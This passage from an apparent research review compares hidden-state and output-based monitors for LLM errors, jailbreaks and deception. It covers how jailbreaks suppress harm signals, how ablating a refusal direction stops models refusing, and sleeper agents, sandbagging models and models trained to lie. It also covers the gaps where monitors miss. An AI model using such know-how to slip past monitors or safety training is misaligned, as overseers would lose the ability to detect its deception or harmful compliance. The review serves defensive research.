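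Using loss as the target also favours confidence, because both are computed from the same probabilities, so the 60.3% may overstate the overlap for other targets. For example, confidence can't explain why Goel and colleagues' probes did much better than output signals on planted errors.

How much hidden states add to output information in detecting incorrect answers depends on the task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first built a detector from output information, then added hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where an answer counted as an error if it named an identifier missing from a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The identifier task left little room for improvement because the identifier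 alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, so a probe could score well there on its own without adding much.

Kazei found even less signal for correctness. On questions about obscure facts, the probe was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question. The same paper's probe separated refusals from made-up answers well. Kazei's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its hidden state must encode the refusal, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the world and the model may not represent it at all. By that reasoning, a representational conflict should be easier to detect than correctness, because it is a property of the hidden state.

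### Entropy as a summary of neuron activity

Hidden states must contain more information than the confidence measures, because the model computes its output probabilities from its hidden states. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to show what the confidence measures leave out in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model answer each problem from a 2024 mathematics contest 64 times and recorded which neurons were active in each response. A neuron counted as active if it made one of the largest direct contributions to the logit of a token the model wrote.

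Chen and colleagues found that stretches of text with more active neurons had higher entropy and lower self-certainty, another confidence score based on token probabilities. When they mapped responses by the overlap of their active neurons, the responses formed clusters, but entropy could differ considerably within a cluster and be similar for responses in separate clusters. They conclude that confidence scores are low-dimensional projections of the neuron activity.

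This part of the study covers one small model and one contest, and the map doesn't show how much of the missing structure relates to correctness. The map would also be a poor way to look for a suppressed answer, because the definition of an active neuron counts only contributions to the token the model wrote. A neuron that supports "Mercury" while the model writes "Venus" may not count as active.

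The researchers tested whether neuron activity can pick out good answers. Choosing the response whose active neurons overlap most with those of its nearest neighbours gave 85.0% accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 contests, compared with 74.6% for the average response and 86.7% for a majority vote over the final answers. In a version of the model without extended reasoning, the overlap method reached 55.0%, while choosing the response with the fewest active neurons reached 61.7% and the vote reached 66.7%. The overlap method therefore did no better than voting in either model, and in the second it did worse than counting active neurons. However, it also works for computer code, where answers are hard to put to a vote, and it can choose early. With the reasoning model, it reached 80.0% after only 32 tokens of each response.

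### How many extra errors the probe catches

A correlation that remains after controls is useful to an operator only if the probe finds errors that confidence monitoring misses. Carmichael let each monitor flag 20% of cases and counted the errors that only the probe flagged. Carmichael reports that, on question answering, the probe catches about one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses.

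Random flagging would catch nearly as many of the errors that confidence misses as the probe does. For GPT-2, Carmichael defines an error as any token with above-median loss. When each monitor flags 20% of tokens, the paper's random baseline implies that confidence catches about 35% of all errors. A second monitor that flagged 20% of tokens at random would catch a fifth of the remaining 65%, or 13.0% of all errors, while the probe caught 14.9%. When each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, the probe caught 10.8% of all errors and random flagging would have caught 8.1%.

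The count somewhat understates the probe's performance because it excludes errors that confidence also flags. But an operator who can tolerate more alarms could lower the threshold on confidence instead of adding the probe. This might well catch more errors, since Carmichael reports that confidence had higher precision than the probe at every flag rate.

The question-answering test used the same kind of probe, trained on Wikipedia text and not adapted to the new tasks. Three models answered reading-comprehension questions, medical exam questions and TruthfulQA. In seven of the nine model-task combinations, the probe alone caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors, and in the other two it caught 6.6% and 4.1%. Carmichael didn't compute a random baseline here, but if confidence again flagged about 35% of the errors, a random signal in place of the probe would alone catch 13%.

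On confident false answers to TruthfulQA, the probe had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.57 and 0.56, so it offers little help with the errors that a confidence monitor handles worst. A probe trained on truth labels might do better, since this one learned only from the loss on Wikipedia text.

### Models that lose the signal during training

In some models, even less of the probe signal remains after controls. The Pythia series has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all with the same tokenizer and much the same training. Six sizes had partial correlations between 0.21 and 0.38 after the standard controls were applied. The 410-million and 1.4-billion models scored 0.105 and 0.106, and a second 1.4-billion model, trained on data without duplicates, scored 0.100. These three are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. Size can't explain their low scores, because the 1-billion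 model falls between the two sizes and scored 0.246. Carmichael also tried nonlinear probes on both sizes, with little improvement.

Saved copies from earlier in training show that the signal was once there:

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
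| 143,000 (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models got much better at predicting text over this period, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model ended up the better predictor. Better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe can still read the signal. Carmichael calls the loss of the signal "observability collapse" and argues that the architecture determines whether training preserves or erases it.

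The erasure is well documented, but its cause is less certain. The numbers of layers and heads vary together in the three collapsed models, so either could be responsible, as could something about these particular training runs. The 1.4-billion model had also recovered to 0.214 by step 64,000 and would have counted as healthy if training had stopped there. Architecture can't fully explain the scores outside Pythia, where Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same width but scored 0.313 and 0.093.

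One probe's collapsed score is also weak evidence about other probes. Llama 3.1 8B lacks a linear signal for token loss beyond confidence, but in the same model, Zeng's probe for conflicting instructions and Tan and colleagues' probe for self-consistent errors both did much better than chance. An operator would have to test each combination of model and target separately.

### Clues in the wording of prepared answers

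A probe could still exploit wording in a teacher-forced test, even when confidence is controlled for. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) checked in *PARALLAX* how far this might explain published results. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and ran a few of the methods on eleven other models.

The control is a text-only score that measures how similar the wrong answer is to the reference answer, using word counts that give rare words more weight. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. SAPLMA is a linear probe on the last token at one layer. DRIFT, the researchers' own method, is a linear probe on how the hidden state changes between four upper layers, averaged over the answer.

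| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Classifier trained on token probabilities | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

On HaluEval, a set of general questions with prepared right and wrong answers, the text-only score is almost perfect without access to the model, so DRIFT's 0.96 is weak evidence that it detects more than wording. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to HaluEval, DRIFT fell to 0.62. Wording may not explain the whole drop, since the model's own errors may also be subtler than the prepared ones. Still, the 0.96 clearly doesn't carry over to real use.

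The text-only score shows that a shortcut exists, but a probe may not use it. SAPLMA, for example, scored only 0.54 on HaluEval, where the shortcut was strongest. The text-only score is also hard to interpret. The published formula compares the wrong answer with the reference, which gives one number per pair and can't identify which of the two answers is wrong. The researchers' code presumably does something different, such as comparing each answer with the reference. A detector in use has no reference answer, so a score computed that way could exaggerate how much the wording alone reveals.

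The HaluBench and RAGTruth prompts don't include a reference answer. On HaluBench, the two probes did far better than P(True) or the average log-probability. Part of their lead may come from training on labelled examples, because a classifier trained only on token probabilities reached 0.76. The probes still scored 0.15 higher than that classifier, and they did well across models, averaging 0.88 over all twelve. This is the best evidence in the study that hidden states add information beyond token probabilities.

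RAGTruth contains answers based on retrieved documents, with errors that experts marked. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method, including the two main probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57 there. In their table, however, one method scored 0.39, and a probe on how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78. They also describe the text-only score as near chance on both HaluBench and RAGTruth, but the table has 0.77 for HaluBench. DRIFT's score on a medical dataset is 0.55 in one table and 0.89 in another. Individual figures from this study therefore deserve some caution, but these discrepancies don't affect the contrast for the two main probes, which did well on HaluBench and no better than guessing on RAGTruth.

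The paper describes both datasets as live, meaning that a model wrote the answers freely. But HaluBench has exactly 250 good and 250 bad answers, and twelve different models are unlikely to all produce that split. The models probably read a fixed set of answers that other systems had written. If so, even the 0.91 doesn't show that a probe can catch a model's own errors as it makes them.

### What this does to the TruthfulQA results

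The largest lead for probes over output signals came from teacher-forced TruthfulQA, where *The Confidence Manifold* reported 0.94 for Qwen2 7B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's text-only score, which involves no training, reached 0.69, so wording could account for a good part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.94. A trained text-only method might account for more, or even all, of it, since a trained probe that saw only the input token vectors did well on Goel and colleagues' planted errors. We can't say how much of the 0.94 reflects truth until someone trains a classifier on the words of the TruthfulQA answers, using the same training and test questions.

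The probes in *PARALLAX* had a much smaller lead. SAPLMA averaged 0.71 across the twelve models, 0.02 above the text-only score. With Llama 3.3 70B, DRIFT was 0.04 above the text-only score, which is within the 0.05 margin the researchers use to flag a possible artefact. P(True), which needs no training, scored 0.68 with the same model. It isn't clear why these probes did so much worse than those in *The Confidence Manifold*, because the studies used different models, layers and ways of dividing the data.

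Designers can remove some artefacts when they construct a direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, first measured how the hidden state changes when a right answer follows a question. That change was very consistent, but it mostly encoded the presence of an answer. Using it to choose among the options in science questions gave 28% accuracy on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44% using the model's own probabilities. Subtracting the average state for wrong answers, instead of the state with no answer, raised accuracy from 28% to 67%. On single answers, their method had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for log-probability. The subtraction removes whatever right and wrong answers have in common, but any difference in their wording remains.

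*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) also tested a simpler explanation, the length of the answer. Length alone gave AUROCs of at most 0.61 on three datasets of prepared answers, including TruthfulQA, where the paper's probes averaged 0.95. Removing the influence of length changed the results by no more than 0.003. This rules out length as the explanation, but not word choice. A stronger check would be to paraphrase the right and wrong answers and see whether the probe still scores as well. The paper's five arguments against an artefact don't include this check.

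One small test used answers that a model wrote itself. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe reached 0.943 on prepared TruthfulQA answers, but the direction between the average states for true and false prepared answers scored 0.477 on the model's own answers to the questions. This shows that a monitor can score very well on prepared answers and still do no better than guessing on the text it would have to monitor. It doesn't show that the model's hidden states lacked the information, because a direction learned from the model's own answers might have worked.

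## Jailbreak detectors compared

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Sometimes the model complies even though its hidden state carries evidence that the request is harmful. Liu, He and colleagues call this representational conflict a "recognition–enforcement gap" in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. Their probes on the middle layers of open models distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with up to 99% accuracy before the models generated any output. The researchers don't claim that the models use this information when generating answers.

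A jailbreak can also succeed without a conflict, by disguising the request so well that the hidden state contains no sign of harm. Even when it does contain one, the monitor's designer has to know where to look for it.

### Directions for refusal and for harm

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

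r = mean(h, harmful) − mean(h, harmless)

They did this at every layer and at each of the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's instruction, and kept the candidate with the best effect on refusal. Removing the part of the hidden state along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with r added, Gemma 7B said it couldn't provide three health benefits of yoga because yoga can be dangerous.

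The refusal direction r controls refusal, but it may be a poor measure of harm. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions, so the subtraction can't separate evidence of harm from preparation to refuse. A monitor that reads only r would tend to miss successful jailbreaks, because in those cases the request is harmful but the model doesn't refuse it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Steering along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), they took the harmfulness direction from the instruction and the refusal direction from the tokens after it. A post about the work describes the reverse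 of a jailbreak, in which a model refuses an instruction it internally represents as harmless.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that safety-relevant activations can persist when a jailbreak succeeds, and used them for detection. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks can suppress the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model starts generating its response.

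### Perplexity of the prompt

A much simpler detector measures how surprising the prompt is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. Perplexity is high for ungrammatical or meaningless text. Some automatically generated attacks contain strings that no person would write, and a filter can reject any prompt above a chosen threshold.

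*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two perplexity filters, one on the whole prompt and one on short windows of it. Windows help because a long prompt can dilute a strange passage. If 180 ordinary tokens have an average loss of 3 and 20 strange ones have an average loss of 9, the whole prompt averages only 3.6, while a window over the strange tokens averages 9. In the paper's tests, attacks optimised for low perplexity could almost always pass the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. The paper still calls perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed".

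*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a perplexity filter against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text, but poorly against one that produces readable text. It can also flag code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity. But it adds almost no computation, since the model already calculates the probabilities used to compute perplexity.

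Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. A perplexity filter is therefore useful for detecting attacks that contain unusual text, but not harmful requests in plain English. Perplexity also has little to do with whether the model is in conflict.

### The course of entropy along a prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tried a scalar signal that keeps more detail. They applied the logit lens at eight layers and computed next-token entropy at each prompt token. They then compared static summaries, such as the mean, with measures of how entropy changes from the start of the prompt to the end.

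One of these measures is Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs in which entropy rises from the earlier token to the later one, minus the share in which it falls. It ranges from −1 to 1. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3, five of the six pairs fall and one rises, so τ is −0.67. Reversing their order changes τ to +0.67 but leaves the mean at 4.125. Another measure, called monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model.

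The comparison covers three models, tested on harmful requests from three standard sets paired with two sets of ordinary prompts. The table gives average AUROCs, taken from a layer about 69% of the way through the model unless marked otherwise.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Mean entropy, last layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
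| Highest entropy at any token | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Monotonicity | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity, with benign look-alikes as the safe set | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

In Nikolenko and colleagues' results, mean entropy at the last layer did nearly as well as monotonicity in Llama and Qwen, and in Gemma the highest single entropy beat both measures of change. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that static summaries carry little signal and changes in entropy carry much more. However, the static figures come from an appendix in which every average is above 0.5, so the researchers may have chosen the sign of some scores after seeing the results. One clear advantage of the trend measures is that τ performed about equally well in all three models.

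The most important row is the bottom one, which covers look-alikes. These are prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief or for instructions on disposing of hazardous medical waste. The AUROCs were below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. In Llama, the AUROC fell to 0.09 for one of the three harmful sets, so the look-alike scored as more harmful in 91% of pairs. The signal must be tracking something other than harmfulness, and the researchers describe it as a response to the structure of prompts, not to harmful meaning. Length and sentence style are obvious candidates, and the researchers list comparisons with length and wording as future work.

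The study also provides little evidence about jailbreaks in the sense used here. Its harmful prompts are mostly plain requests, and it includes no check of whether any model complied. The Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the training that teaches a chat model to refuse, so a conflict between harm and refusal can't explain their results.

A newer defence uses entropy differently. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, measure how widely a model spreads its attention while it writes. They found the raw value unreliable, because harmless prompts can produce broad attention and harmful ones narrow attention, so they subtract the value for the prompt itself:

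ΔH = H(recent tokens) − H(end of prompt) − margin

When ΔH stays high, the defence weakens or reverses the updates that one layer makes to the hidden state. It blocked an average of 97% of attacks in one of the three main models and 98% in another. This is good evidence that a calibrated scalar signal can drive a defence, but weaker evidence that the signal can detect harmful prompts, because changing the layer's updates may disrupt attacks even if the signal separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly. The researchers say that the signal isn't a label of harmfulness.

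### SALLIE and a perplexity filter

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tests a perplexity filter and several hidden-state detectors on the same test set. The paper's own detector, also called SALLIE, takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, it finds the nearest examples in a labelled collection by cosine similarity and computes the share that are malicious, then averages this share over a range of layers. SALLIE uses direction, because cosine similarity ignores length, but it isn't limited to one axis, because the labelled examples can lie in many places.

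These are the results for text. HiddenDetect and PIShield are earlier hidden-state detectors, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged each prompt by reading it.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 33% | 33% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 30% | 2% |
| PIShield | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 61% | 68% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE, Gemma 3 | 80% | 75% | 6% |
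| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 70% | 24% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 93% | 99% | 0% |

The perplexity filter did worse than flagging a third of all texts at random. It was unlikely to do well on this test, though, because the text jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, one of the sets of plain harmful requests that Nikolenko and colleagues used. PIShield flagged everything, which shows that access to hidden states doesn't make a detector useful. A model that only read the prompt did best on text, although it takes more computation than SALLIE's single pass.

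Azov and colleagues set the thresholds for the detectors in the first six rows so that each flagged at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in separate validation data. On the test data, the detectors flagged between 0.2% and 100% of harmless inputs. SALLIE on Gemma 3 flagged 6%, which is 60 times the limit. An operator who sets a threshold on one mix of traffic could get a very different false alarm rate on another.

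### A learned direction at 1% false alarms

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared perplexity with a learned direction more strictly. The study used twelve small models from four families and learned each direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It first removed the prompts' final punctuation, because nearly all the harmful prompts in the training set ended in a full stop and the harmless ones didn't. That difference alone separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.99.

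The learned direction had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Perplexity, computed with the same models on the same prompts, stayed below 0.78 and caught fewer than 5% in every model. The direction also held up against harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. (These weren't the look-alikes that defeated the entropy trend, so the two results aren't directly comparable.)

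The 80% is less impressive because the 1% threshold comes from the test data and all the harmful prompts were plain requests. Setting the threshold this way avoids the drift that SALLIE suffered, and with 750 harmless test prompts, the threshold depends on only seven or eight of them. On the same test, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two separate safety models that read only text, caught 93% and over 99% of the harmful prompts. A third, ShieldGemma, caught only 30% despite an AUROC of 0.94.

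Llorente-Saguer extracted the direction from four chat models in two ways. One used the largest value of each entry of the hidden state across the prompt's tokens. The other used the hidden state at the last token of the chat format, as in the work on the refusal direction. The two directions were 73 degrees apart on average, yet each had an AUROC of about 0.99 on the kind of hidden state it came from. When each was tested on the other kind, the AUROCs were still 0.98 and 0.94.

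The two directions can both work despite being 73 degrees apart, partly because they overlap more than the angle suggests. Their cosine is 0.29, while two random directions in a space of a thousand dimensions are usually within 4 degrees of a right angle. They are also applied to different inputs, since a vector made from the largest entries of many states needn't match the hidden state at any one token.

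Removing the last-token direction from the data lowered the AUROC of a newly fitted last-token detector by 0.19 to 0.40, but changed the AUROC of detectors based on the largest entries by at most 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the extraction method, which needn't be the feature the model uses. Calling either method's direction *the* harm direction would therefore be a mistake.

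A direction learned from a base model can also work less well on the chat version. In Gemma 3, the base model's direction caught only 18% of harmful prompts in the chat version at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 75% for a direction learned from the chat version itself, though its AUROC was still 0.92. The drop was much smaller in the other three families.

### Evidence before the last token

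The harmful requests discussed so far mostly appear in plain form. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested probes on the same requests inside jailbreaks. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt through 64 learned directions, so they are subspace monitors. Their training data contained only plain harmful prompts and harmless ones.

| Model | Plain requests caught | Same requests in jailbreaks caught | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
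|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 72% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 87% | 33% |
| OLMo3 7B | 95% | 64% | 36% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but also flag more look-alikes, and the probes already flag about a quarter to a third of those. Adding directions doesn't reliably help. Going from 64 to 1,024 directions raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 72% to 78% in Llama but lowered it from 64% to 56% in OLMo3.

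Doda then measured how much of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts lies in the probe's 64 directions. They contained between 2.4% and 3.5% of its squared length, compared with about 1.6% for a random direction in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space. The probe therefore captures very little of what distinguishes the jailbreaks it misses from harmless prompts. More generally, a monitor can't detect changes outside the directions it measures.

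The probe was also reading the wrong part of the text. Doda could locate the original request in some of the missed jailbreaks (87 of 250 in Llama, for example). In every one of these, across all three models, the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens, but the score had dropped by the last token.

In the next test, the monitor takes the highest score at any token. It catches every jailbreak but also flags every harmless look-alike. High scores in the middle of a prompt are therefore common, so a high score at the harmful request may not show that the model recognised the harm and then lost track of it. Azov and colleagues had similar trouble when they averaged hidden states over all the tokens of a text, which pushed false alarms above 80%.

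Doda got better results by modelling the whole sequence. The method reduces each token's hidden state to 64 numbers and fits one statistical model to sequences from harmful prompts and another to sequences from harmless ones. The score is the difference in how well the two models explain a new prompt:

score = (1/T) · [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)]

It caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the look-alikes, an improvement on both counts. But the test included no harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreak wording. A detector that responded only to that wording would also have scored well, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from detecting harm.

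*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a monitor that failed in the opposite way. It learns what hidden states look like on harmless prompts and flags departures from that. It caught 92% to 100% of one well-known family of jailbreaks, but between 27% and 92% of plain harmful requests, depending on the model. A detector trained on the same hidden states with labelled jailbreaks had AUROCs of at least 0.986 on those plain requests, so the hidden states did contain the information needed to detect them. Which prompts a hidden-state monitor misses depends heavily on which prompts its designers contrasted when they built it.

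### Monitoring the answer as it appears

The evidence may also appear after the prompt ends. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden states at the end of a jailbreak prompt often overlap with those for harmless prompts, then drift towards the harmful ones as the model writes. The drift took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold in Llama 2 7B, but crossed it almost immediately in Vicuna 7B.

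Their monitor, TrajGuard, computes a score for each new token at eight layers:

risk = distance to harmless centre − distance to harmful centre

TrajGuard adjusts the distances for how much each group normally varies in each direction. It smooths the scores over recent tokens and averages them across layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the model and uses either that same model (the default) or a second one to check whether the text so far is unsafe.

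TrajGuard cut the average success rate across twelve kinds of attack from 75% to 5% in Vicuna and from 57% to 4% in Llama 3.1 8B. Its hidden-state score wasn't precise enough to do this alone. Without the second check, which reads the text, false alarms rose by 18.4 percentage points over the unprotected model, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. A version that dropped the hidden-state score and ran the check every 40 tokens also added just 1.0 point, but took about four times as much extra time. The directional score therefore mainly saves computation by deciding when to run the check.

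The main comparisons include no perplexity or entropy detector. The strongest alternative to TrajGuard was Qwen3Guard, a safety model given only the prompt. It let through 8% of attacks in Vicuna and did slightly better than TrajGuard in Mistral 7B, with 9% against 10%. TrajGuard also had access to part of the answer, so its lead in the other models is harder to attribute to hidden states. It typically reacts after 18 to 86 tokens, when a reader might also notice the harm.

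### Norms of safe and harmful prompts

According to an informal report, harmful and safe prompts differ mainly in the norm of their hidden states. In Pythia 1.4B, the average hidden states for the two groups had a cosine similarity above 0.99 until near the last layer, but those for safe prompts had larger norms. The experimenter took this as a sign that refusal depends on the norm of the hidden state rather than its direction.

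A cosine of 0.99 doesn't support that conclusion, because hidden states often share a large common component that makes their averages nearly parallel even when they differ in other ways. For example, the states (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a cosine of 0.998 and the same norm, but a probe on the second entry separates them. Pythia is a base model with no training to refuse, so it is poorly suited to studying refusal. Averaging over tokens may also have let differences in prompt length affect the norms.

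By contrast, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that average hidden-state sizes looked broadly similar for harmless and jailbreak prompts, especially in Llama and Mistral, and differed consistently only in particular places in the network. Norms may carry some information in those places, but neither result includes an AUROC for a norm detector, so neither shows that one would work.

### Which comparisons were matched

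A fair comparison of scalar and directional detectors would use the same prompts, models and false-alarm rate for both. Only one of these studies meets all three conditions.

| Study | What it compares | Same prompts | Same models | Same false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llorente-Saguer | Perplexity and a learned direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, 1% |
| Azov and colleagues | Perplexity and hidden-state detectors | Yes | No, one result for perplexity and three for SALLIE | Same target, very different actual rates |
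| Nikolenko and colleagues | Static entropy and its course | Yes | Yes | No, AUROC only |
| Doda | Last-token probes and whole sequences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | TrajGuard and text-based defences | Yes | Yes | No |

The learned direction did much better in the one matched comparison, but that comparison used plain harmful requests, which perplexity filters were not designed to catch. The two studies at the bottom of the table tested requests inside jailbreaks, and neither included a scalar detector in its main comparison. These studies therefore do not show whether a direction works better than a well-calibrated entropy signal on the attacks most likely to produce a conflict between recognising harm and refusing.

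## Deception detectors compared

Deception here means output that departs from what the model internally represents as true, so sincere false beliefs do not count. A lie is therefore a representational conflict by definition, and a probe that detects such conflicts should detect lies well.

Entropy is a weaker signal of deception, because a model can assign as much probability to a lie as to the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to answer simple yes-or-no questions wrongly. The wrong answer got more than 99% of the combined probability of the two answers. Entropy calculated over only those two answers would be below 0.06 nats. It may be higher when a model lies in response to open-ended questions, which usually have one true answer and many false ones.

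### How researchers label a lie

Researchers can't directly check what a model believes, so they have to construct cases where they have good reason to think they know. The easiest way is to prompt the model to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) collected trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question once with a prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that encourages lying, drawing from 64 prompts of each kind. The correct answer under the neutral prompt is good evidence that the model knows the answer. But the instruction to lie is also part of the model's input, so a detector can score well by detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

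Role-play raises a different problem: a model in character may have temporarily adopted the character's beliefs, in which case its hidden state needn't contradict its answer. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They get around the problem by counting an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default assistant's consistent answer.

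Other tests put the model under pressure without mentioning lies. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B responded deceptively to 47% of the scenarios in one such test, DeceptionBench. These cases are closer to what an operator would worry about, but they require a judge to decide whether each response is deceptive. In this study, the judge was another language model, which read the reasoning and the answer.

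Researchers can also train a model to hide something, but the trained model may not be lying. A model trained to say "Venus" might still represent "Mercury", might have come to believe "Venus", or might have learned the word as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They trained 13 new ones from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One denies knowing the user's gender but picks feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentence into French. To check that the hidden beliefs weren't just memorised lines, they tested the models on tasks unlike the training data. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, while the gender models acted on the assumed gender in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model.

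### Sleeper agents and faulty rules

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, was the first prominent success. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well until a trigger appears in the prompt, and whose hidden behaviour survives safety training. The probe needed almost no data. According to von Klinski and colleagues, the researchers asked "Are you a helpful AI?", took the hidden states for the answers "yes" and "no", and subtracted one from the other. Haralambiev's *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROCs above 0.99 for these probes.

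A similar detector did much worse in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025). The researchers trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains a name from one list ("Alice") and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another ("Bob"). Their detector learned its direction from common misconceptions and correct statements. In Mistral 7B, it distinguished the two modes with an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.82 for a detector that measures how far a hidden state lies from the normal average. On addition problems, the direction-based detector scored 0.45.

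Johnston and colleagues' result limits how widely the sleeper-agent result applies but doesn't overturn it, because they used different training data for the probe and their models followed a bad rule without any intention to deceive. The detector also scored about the same whether the faulty rule gave a wrong answer (0.64) or happened to give the right one (0.63), so what it detected had more to do with which mode the model was in than with whether the answer was false.

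### Probes for the intention to deceive

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) introduced the probe that most later studies build on. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, followed by the same fragment of a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the". Because the fragment stops before the fact is complete, the probe can't learn from whether the text is true and must rely on what the instruction changed in the hidden state. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced the probe for use on censored Chinese models, describes the original as a logistic regression after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B.

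Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, and that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across harmless responses. With the threshold set on averages, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. This is still a good result, but an operator relying on the original figure would miss nearly seven times as many lies as expected.

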